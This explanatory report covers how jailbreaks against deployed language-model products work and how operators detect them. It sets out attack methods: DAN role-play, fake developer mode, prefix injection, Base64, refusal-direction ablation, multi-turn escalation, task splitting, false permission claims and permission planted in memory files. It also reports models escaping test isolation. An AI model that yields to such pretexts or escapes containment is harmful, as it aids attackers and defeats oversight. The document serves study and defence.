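# Jailbreaks against deployed LLM products: how they work and how operators detect and respond to them

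## What a jailbreak is and how a deployed product enforces its rules

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from phones and games consoles, which owners "jailbreak" to remove limits the maker built in. To jailbreak a language model, the user needs no special software and types the attack into the same box as any other question. The target may be a general chatbot or the help window of an online shop.

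The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it, and the operator is the company that runs the product people talk to. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (called operators here) and users.

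*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(*P*) to the model, which returns the answer *R* = M(T(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*) = true, meaning that the answer does what the original request asked for. A prompt that fools the model into a useless answer therefore counts as a failure. The answer is judged against *P* rather than T(*P*) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, points out that the attacker's prompt has to get past the safeguard and still carry enough of the harmful intent to produce a harmful answer. If the request is disguised too heavily, the model can't recognise it either.

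Other work uses a looser definition. *AISA* (2026), also a defence paper, counts any user prompt that elicits harmful or policy-violating content. The two definitions differ on undisguised requests that a model should refuse but answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download). The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of undisguised harmful prompts and 18.65% of those in jailbreak form. Under the looser definition, the undisguised prompts that succeeded are jailbreaks too. The stricter definition seems more useful here because it helps separate cases where somebody got around a safeguard from cases where the safeguard was missing.

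### The rules a product has to keep

Most of this research concerns harmful content. Deployed products also have rules unrelated to weapons or crime, and users can try to talk a model out of those in much the same way. A "compliance constraint" is any rule of either kind that a product must follow while running, whether it comes from the provider's policy, the operator's instructions or the law.

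Suppose an online pharmacy in the United States runs its help window on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. One provider's rule, which applies to the pharmacy's customers and all other users, is Anthropic's published ban on using the model to write, improve or debug malware. The same page lists taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use. An operator's business rule might be that the assistant never offers a discount that isn't on the current price list. Breaking that rule costs the pharmacy money but endangers nobody. A legal rule comes from the health-privacy law HIPAA, which bars the pharmacy from disclosing a customer's prescriptions to a stranger, through a chatbot or otherwise.

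These rules enter the product in different ways. The provider can train and test a model against its own rules for months. The model first receives the discount rule as a line of text when a conversation begins. The privacy law binds the pharmacy whether or not anyone has written it into the software.

### One request on its way through

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether a cold remedy is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy's software first places a system prompt in front of the question. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a system prompt as standing instructions that the model treats as more trustworthy than the user's messages. The pharmacy's system prompt might tell the model to answer from the product leaflet and to send questions about a customer's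 own condition to a pharmacist.

The prompt then goes through a check, usually a classifier, which is a separate, smaller model or detector that judges whether a text breaks a rule. The customer's question passes. If it had asked for malware, the classifier could have stopped it before the main model answered. When that happens on Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists allowing, monitoring and blocking as possible responses. The main model can also start writing while the check runs, as in the design that *DoubtProbe* studies, where the user sees nothing until the check has finished.

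The main model now reads the system prompt and the question together. Its safety training has taught it to decline certain requests, but nothing in this question calls for a refusal, so it begins to answer, one fragment of text at a time. Another check can monitor the answer as the model writes it. Xu and colleagues distinguish defences that intervene during the writing, for instance by cutting it off, from filters that examine the finished text. Some of these checks are exchange classifiers, which judge the answer together with its prompt. Others are activation probes, classifiers that need very little compute and read the main model's internal numerical states instead of its words. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its test, also mentions monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers.

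The customer gets the leaflet's warning and a suggestion to ask the pharmacist. The product then logs the exchange, which may later be reviewed with the rest of the account's activity. If the question was innocent, there is no misuse to find. If a review does find misuse, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of a statement by the company.

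| Layer | Who controls it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator | Nothing: its text is fixed before the user arrives |
| Check on the prompt | Provider, operator or both | The user's message, often with the conversation so far |
| Safety training | Provider | Everything in the model's input, including the system prompt |
| Check on the answer | Provider, operator or both | The answer so far; in some designs also the prompt, the reasoning or the internal states |
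| Logging | Each company, for its own systems | Whatever passes through that company's servers |
| Account review | Provider for its own customers, operator for its users | Many conversations side by side, with account details |

Not every product has all six layers. Timm and colleagues observe that the provider of a hosted model, which customers reach only through the provider's servers, can add defences beyond safety training and usually does. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Operators can build some of these defences themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says classifiers and end-user monitoring may also suit companies that configure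 their own deployments.

An operator has a practical reason to do so. The provider's classifiers have no information about the pharmacy's price list. The provider also usually sees a single business account rather than the pharmacy's thousands of customers, unless the pharmacy passes on an identifier for each one. The pharmacy cannot inspect the model's training or adjust the provider's filters.

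### Four things that are not jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls this a direct attack, as opposed to one that arrives in outside content. In the second kind, known as indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or document for a model to read on another person's behalf. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to rate it highly. The recruiter is then both the user and the victim. The attack exploits the model's difficulty in distinguishing instructions it should follow from material it should only read, so the model need not break any safety rule for it to work. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since planted text may itself contain a jailbreak, but they need different remedies. Closing the recruiter's account, for instance, would not stop the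 applicant's attack.

It is less clear whether disclosure of the system prompt counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and puts techniques for extracting them outside the scope of its work on cyber jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues also leave extraction out of their benchmark. But if a pharmacy has told its model to keep its instructions confidential, disclosure breaks a business rule and shows an attacker which other rules to target. An attacker who reads a rule against unlisted discounts still hasn't obtained a discount.

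Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by retraining or editing it, with no need for a persuasive prompt. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2026 that researchers using an open-source tool called Heretic did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 in minutes on consumer hardware. This method changes the model itself, and there is no provider's filter to get past. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude fine-tuning, or further training, from the attacker's powers. Open-weight models can still be jailbroken in the ordinary sense. All eight models that Maple and colleagues tested were open-weight, and the attacks on them used only the prompt.

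Finally, some people have permission to use a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model as Fable 5, gave it fewer safeguards and released it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A partner who uses Mythos 5 for a task that Fable 5 would block, within the terms of that access, has not bypassed any safeguards. OpenAI likewise reduced its models' safeguards for internal tests of their hacking ability. During those tests, the models broke out of their isolation and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of containment but not a jailbreak, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself.

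### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* provides the most useful terms for describing these differences. Anthropic published it on June 30, 2026, while preparing to restore a model it had suspended after a US export-control order.

The terms for different kinds of jailbreak depend on the idea of a safety margin. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. This band is the margin, and each legitimate request blocked is a false positive. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier, but only for requests inside the margin or, at worst, ambiguous ones, and never reaches the behaviour the safeguard is meant to stop. A narrow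 harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with the same technique.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that Anthropic uses as its example of a minor one. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about what else it might have made Fable 5 do. Anthropic was also assessing a jailbreak of its own product.

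A "universal" jailbreak works across many requests, not necessarily across models, and one that works on one model may fail completely on another. FAR.AI defines the term by attack success rate, the share of attempts or target requests for which an attack obtains a forbidden answer. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when that rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares such a jailbreak to a "reusable key". The testers found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but a random search through 1,000 candidate attacks found 63 for Grok 4.5. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a technique that works on 70% of requests would be almost as useful to an attacker as one that works on 75%.

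A jailbreak's severity also depends on more than its breadth. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores breadth separately from capability gain, which is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The scale also allows a higher final rating, even for a narrow technique, when a single output is dangerous enough, such as one describing a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026 also grades both scope and capability gain.

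### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker targeting a hosted product normally has what *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes as black-box access. The attacker can send prompts and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights or internal calculations. The filters are hidden as well, and *AISA* assumes that the attacker does not know which defences the target uses, if any.

In practice the attacker knows a little more than that. Xu and colleagues say a black-box attacker can read refusals and adapt the next prompt. An attacker who sees a notice that Fable 5 has handed a request to Opus 4.8 also learns that a classifier stepped in, which a plain refusal by the model would not reveal. Anthropic has also published the categories its cyber classifiers are meant to block. And an attacker can develop a prompt on an open-weight model, where every internal value is visible, and then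 try it on the real target.

An attacker's great advantage is being able to reword the same request as many times as patience and money allow, and only one version has to work. Attackers often put in less effort than that, and *AISA* treats someone who writes a prompt by hand or copies one from an online forum as the most common case. Copied prompts can stop working because providers patch those that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to do worse for this reason, so they mostly adapted the underlying methods into new prompts.

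However, the attacker usually has an account, which the operator or provider can close. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. A long run of failed attempts therefore risks getting the account closed, even if each attempt costs only a few cents. An attacker whose prompt works the first time leaves much less for a reviewer to find.

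## Why a model trained to refuse can still be led to comply

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse some of them. This training makes some answers more probable and others less so, but it doesn't give the model a rule that it must check before it answers. A prompt can therefore shift those probabilities back toward complying.

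### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and most explanations of jailbreaks still start there. The paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now several generations old, but its terms for the two failures remain in use.

Competing objectives arise because a model has learned to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker looks for a prompt that makes them conflict. In one attack, prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is the forbidden answer. In a test on GPT-4, replacing the phrase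 with "Hello!" stopped the model from producing the harmful material. Another attack bans the words that refusals usually contain. When the rules were reversed to encourage apologies, the prompt obtained no forbidden answers. These comparisons rule out the possibility that any long or odd prompt would have worked.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Large models learn it during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but their safety training probably included few or no such requests. This weakness can grow as models improve, because better models can understand more kinds of disguised requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that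 scale alone would not solve the problem and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The researchers' attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy.

Both explanations are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the causes of particular failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. It proposes that these attacks work because the safety training did not cover the combination.

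### Safety training that stops after the first few words

Prefix injection also exploits a weakness in how models learn to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the base model had to continue from the opening words of a refusal, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its replies with a refusal.

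To find out whether real models had taken this shortcut, the researchers measured how far the two versions diverged at each token. They took a harmful instruction and a complete harmful answer. At position *k*, both models received the instruction and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, and each gave a probability to every possible next token *v*. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

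D(*k*) = Σ p_chat(*v*) × log [ p_chat(*v*) / p_base(*v*) ], summed over all *v*

The divergence between the chat model and the base model is zero when they make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. For both Llama and Gemma models, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer themselves, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

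Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model generates, rarely supplies such examples either, because a model that reliably refuses in its first words almost never produces the partial harmful answers it could learn to recover from.

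One remedy is to write those examples deliberately. The researchers found that training on answers that start badly and then turn to refusal made several attacks less effective. More recent methods go further, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with a standard method on three models. Average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0 with staged training, on the study's scale. Deeper refusals are evidently possible, so the 2024 result is best read as a description of how developers trained models at the time.

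### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

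r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated this difference at many layers and positions and kept the one, r, that best controlled refusal in a validation test. They then removed the part of each activation x that lies along r by computing x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. After this change, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests complied far more often. Adding r made models refuse more. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

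A user of a hosted product cannot edit activations, but a prompt can act on the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that an algorithm finds and appends to a request, weaken the refusal direction. Their results also showed that refusal does not depend on this direction alone. With the direction edited out, Llama 2 7B gave forbidden answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one.

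Later studies found that more than one direction is involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. The single direction remains a useful approximation. In November 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still extracted one per layer from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this time by comparing prompts the models had refused with prompts they had answered.

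### Reading the internal states to catch a jailbreak

If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact, a detector may be able to read that recognition directly. Activation probes in commercial products rely on this possibility. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of this recognition gets stronger as a harmful answer goes on but is hard to see in the answer's own tokens. It becomes clear when the system inserts, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

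Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used a model's internal states to both detect and interrupt attacks. They compressed the activations at each layer into a small set of features and trained a simple classifier for each layer to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been modified not to refuse, and made it skip any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, while 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer.

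The 78 includes cases in which the model produced broken or repetitive text, which is a successful block but not a refusal. The prompts were mostly persona and role-play attacks, and none were optimised by an algorithm. The classifiers may have partly learned what persona and role-play prompts look like, which would help less against an unfamiliar attack.

A broader comparison shows that detectors, too, can fail on kinds of input that their training did not cover. In their *SoK* survey, Xu and colleagues tested five defences on two small open-weight models, and a detector that reads hidden states did best overall. It blocked at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for 11 of 13 attacks. It blocked only 32% on one model and 46% on the other for an attack spread over several turns, and 20% and 49% for a multilingual attack.

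### What training has changed since

Two newer kinds of training deal more directly with the failures that *Jailbroken* described. One teaches the model to rank instructions by their source. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI described a version called the "instruction hierarchy," in which the system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks text from a web page or a tool. If a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant to forget its earlier instructions, a model with this training has learned that the system prompt should take priority. The ranking helps less when the customer's request doesn't openly conflict with anything the operator wrote.

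The other, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about its safety policy before it answers. In principle this helps with both of the older problems, because the model can work out what a disguised request means before it starts its reply, and it depends less on the first words of that reply.

Some models trained this way do resist better. Across 13 attacks, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 59.2% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16.8% against o1-mini, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. The researchers suggest that reasoning about policy, extensive red-teaming and layered defences all contributed, but they did not test these causes separately. The average was 61.8% against Qwen3-235B, from 2025, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. One attack that hides the request inside another task still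 succeeded 68.5% of the time against o1-mini and 79.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The stronger results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't establish how much training has improved, because hosted products usually have other defences around the model.

### When a harmful and a harmless user send the same text

A parent who finds an open packet of painkillers next to a toddler might ask the pharmacy's assistant how many tablets would be dangerous. Someone planning a poisoning could send exactly the same message. This is the problem of dual use. Unlike in the problems above, the model may understand the request perfectly and its safety training may work as intended, but the text does not show why the user is asking. The second user may not have disguised anything, so under the stricter definition of a jailbreak, they may not have carried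 one out.

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) state in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that identical text cannot reveal a difference in intent. In November 2026, they reported a survey in which 95 people considered seven requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. They told participants that refusing might turn away ordinary users and that answering might help malicious ones.

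| Request | Inclined to refuse | Neutral or unsure | Inclined to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Common scams, to check whether the user's parents fell for one | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| How a thief carried out a burglary in the news | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| How scammers obtain personal data, to prevent it | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
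| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| Which pornographic sites to block for a child | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |

The respondents did not all agree on any request. Even for the request about the bomb, about one person in eight leaned towards having the model answer. The survey was small, and it measured what people want from a model, not what is safe to tell them. It does suggest that a provider cannot solve the problem by finding a response that everyone considers correct.

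The same study tested how well models screen requests for harmful motives. Requests with obvious signs of an attack rarely got through, while those that resembled ordinary questions often did. Xu, Ying and colleagues do not claim that the resemblance caused the attacks to succeed. A filter given the pattern of their own attack blocked most of its prompts, but they did not measure how many legitimate requests it would also have blocked, so it is unclear whether the filter could tell the two apart or simply refused more requests.

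Information from outside the text, such as the user's history or verified access for professionals, can help. The model can also limit its answer. For the painkillers, it could tell the user to contact poison control immediately and leave out any detail that would help a poisoner.

### Arguments that perfect resistance is impossible

Several theoretical results imply that no amount of ordinary training or filtering will stop every attack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, model a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

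P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt arrives. Each sentence of a prompt then shifts the weights, because some sentences are much more typical of one component than of the other. If an attacker keeps adding sentences typical of P₋, its weight approaches one, however small it was at the start. The researchers proved that a prompt of this many sentences can be enough:

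(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

β is a lower bound on how strongly a typical sentence from the bad component separates the two, and ε is how close the attacker needs to get to the bad component's level of behaviour. Safety training that reduces α makes the required prompt longer, but only logarithmically. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds about 6.9/β sentences. For Llama models, the researchers estimated β at between 5 and 20, so the addition comes to less than one and a half sentences. Only reducing α to zero would remove the guarantee.

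The proof assumes that the bad component stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. It also covers only the model, with no filter around it. The construction does work in practice on Llama 2 13B Chat, where about three sentences undid the trained behaviour. But Wolf and colleagues generated those sentences with a copy of the model retrained to misbehave, which a customer of a hosted product usually cannot make. The behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness, are also very different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon.

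Filtering the model's answers has a different problem, which *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes. The paper starts from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, so the paper adds a second argument for answers of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to write its answer in a secret code. A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and any harmless-looking answer stands for a forbidden one under some code. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter must therefore block everything or allow everything.

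The theorem assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes and that the filter doesn't know the encoding. Real models often apply encodings imperfectly, though tools that run programs help. An exchange classifier sees the user's instructions along with the answer, so it has evidence that the theorem leaves out. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what a complicated instruction does may require running it. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring.

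A prompt filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects can miss instructions that the model can decode. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves this with time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and uses a model specially constructed to solve them.

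A provider also cannot easily prove that a product has no remaining weakness. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies models that might disclose protected content. Anyone can quickly check whether a given prompt causes a leak. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that there is none is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper also reports an experiment with planted secrets, which examined 30 cases in which at least one of 4,096 prompts caused a leak. A random check of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those cases.

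A proof that a successful prompt exists does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it on a particular product, and the hardness result of Feng and Stiller applies to an attacker's search as much as to a defender's. Measured costs vary a great deal. For models and subjects on which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that finding one with their search method, if one existed, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. A better method could lower that cost, and an attacker who wants the answer to a single question does not need a universal jailbreak.

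## False permission, role-play and divided tasks

Many jailbreaks are simple enough to write by hand. The attacker gives the model a story, a reason to help or a series of small requests, reads the reply and adjusts the next message. Criminals still worked this way in 2026, but they preferred different methods from those that first made jailbreaks famous.

### Role-play and the prompts of 2022 and 2023

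Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users began to share prompts that told the model to play a character with no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts shared only one.

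The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families, only 11 of which had nine or more members. DAN and its close variants give the model a new character and repeatedly state that the character is free of the rules. A later family adds the false claim that the model is running in a special developer mode. This resembles privilege escalation in computer security, where an intruder gains an administrator's rights. Other families put the request inside a fictional world, ask for the answer as a story, or declare the conversation an exception to the usual ethics.

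Role-play creates the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, because the instruction to stay in character competes with safety training. It is also hard to detect from the prompt, since most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were close in meaning to ordinary requests to play a game or a character. Checking the answer is easier, because instructions for a crime are just as useful when a fictional character gives them. Defenders can also look for near-copies of circulating prompts and for long preambles. The collected jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of a regular prompt, though longer ones were not reliably more successful.

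To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers combined 55 prompts from the 11 largest families with 390 forbidden questions. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 51.7% on average with one, and all of them with the most effective one. Across all 13 subjects the average rose less, from 41.0% to 68.5%, partly because the model already answered nearly every question on some subjects, such as political lobbying.

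In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 on which the same jailbreaks succeeded only 10.3% of the time. The model's answers to undisguised questions had hardly changed, but with some of the jailbreaks attached it refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. It seems to have detected the jailbreak prompts rather than the harm in the questions. Random typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

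Safety training now prevents much of this. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes DAN, role-play and hypothetical framing as substantially mitigated, although variants persist. More ordinary roles have remained more effective. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent developing attack strategies against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini had no success in its first four rounds. Its first successes, three in 66 attempts, came from prompts that gave a named professional an ordinary reason to need one narrow piece of technical work. Later runs succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time.

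Current models also still differ in how well they resist persuasion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5, 1,282 from Fable 5.1 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. It attributes the gap to persuasion rather than to attacks that search adaptively for a weakness.

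### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also start with a question the model ought to answer and move towards the forbidden one over several turns. The best-known version is Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports a success rate above 70% for Crescendo and explains that single-turn checks miss it because each message looks harmless when read alone.

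*Automating Deception* (2025) compares escalation to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The paper turned the idea into a five-turn procedure, tested it on seven models and found substantial differences in how well they resisted. The comparison may be only an analogy, since a model continues the text it is given, and by the fourth or fifth turn that text includes several of its own helpful answers on the subject.

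*AMT-X* cites research in which human attackers, working over several turns, succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept automated single-turn attacks below a 10% success rate. This result isn't directly comparable with the 70% figure for Crescendo because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, such studies differ in how many turns they allow, which requests they test and what they count as success.

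Escalation most directly defeats a check that reads only the latest message. Someone reading the whole conversation could notice the questions becoming more specific, or a refusal followed by a slightly smaller version of the same request. These patterns are still difficult to detect automatically, and even the best detector in Xu and colleagues' comparison did poorly against an escalation attack.

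### Dividing the task

An attacker can split a forbidden task into parts, send each part to the model separately, often in a new session, and assemble the results. Escalation eventually leads to a forbidden request, but with a divided task the model may never receive one.

Dividing a task fits awkwardly with the strict definition of a jailbreak, which covers one answer to one forbidden request. No single answer does what the attacker wants, and each may be something the model should provide. The technique therefore gets past every safeguard that judges one exchange at a time, including a well-trained model. Only someone who can connect sessions can detect it, by finding what the parts have in common, such as the same target appearing in jobs that look unrelated.

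Attackers often combine divided tasks with a false identity. According to Anthropic's account in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, hackers in a 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude small tasks without their context and told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm.

### Claiming permission, once or permanently

The simplest method is to claim permission. The user says that they own the computer under attack, or that a client has hired them to test it. This defeats the model's judgement about context, because the right response to a security request depends on whether the owner has agreed. A defender may be able to compare the claim with what the user does next. For example, someone testing a home network has no obvious need to reach thousands of strangers' machines.

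Some AI tools also keep memory or instruction files, which they read at the start of each session. An attacker can write the false claim of permission there once and not have to argue for it again. A filter that sees only new messages could miss it, but a permanent note that every target has already given approval is unusually clear evidence of misuse to anyone who inspects the files.

### What attackers' own logs contain

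The fullest account of these methods in real use is *Keep going bro you've got this*, which Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published on August 4, 2026. AI coding tools log prompts on the machine where they run, and the researchers collected these logs from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini, who leads the work, told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026) that the attackers had exposed the material online through their own security mistakes.

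Biasini's team found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Claims of ownership were among the most common pretexts. Attackers also often described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Others divided the task, chose neutral verbs or wrote their permission into memory files. These are the main operations in the report:

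| Operation | Pretext or method | What came of it | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding targets with traffic | Testing protection for a home network | A basic working tool; the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The model resisted later changes |
| Bulk email to old addresses | Recipients were the sender's former users | A platform holding tens of millions of records | Email authentication failed throughout |
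| Stealing passwords and keys through React2Shell, a known flaw in web software | 121 types of command approved in advance | A list of 9,180 hosts and data from 54 of them | Wrong labels and features that did not work |
| Cryptocurrency fraud | Permission stored in memory | A chatbot built to scam people, with automated scanning | Not reported |
| Attacks on apps inside Telegram | A hacker persona, then a switch to an uncensored model | Over 1,300 users' records and copies of victims' apps | The first model refused |
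| Hephaestus, an automated break-in toolkit | Divided tasks and neutral wording | Break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia | Little or no resistance found |
| Testing Brazilian websites | Authorised work, or the user's own site | A password-guessing tool | About 1.9 million guesses and no login |
| Watching live camera services | A capture-the-flag contest | Recordings, some almost a day long | An attempt to take over the server failed |

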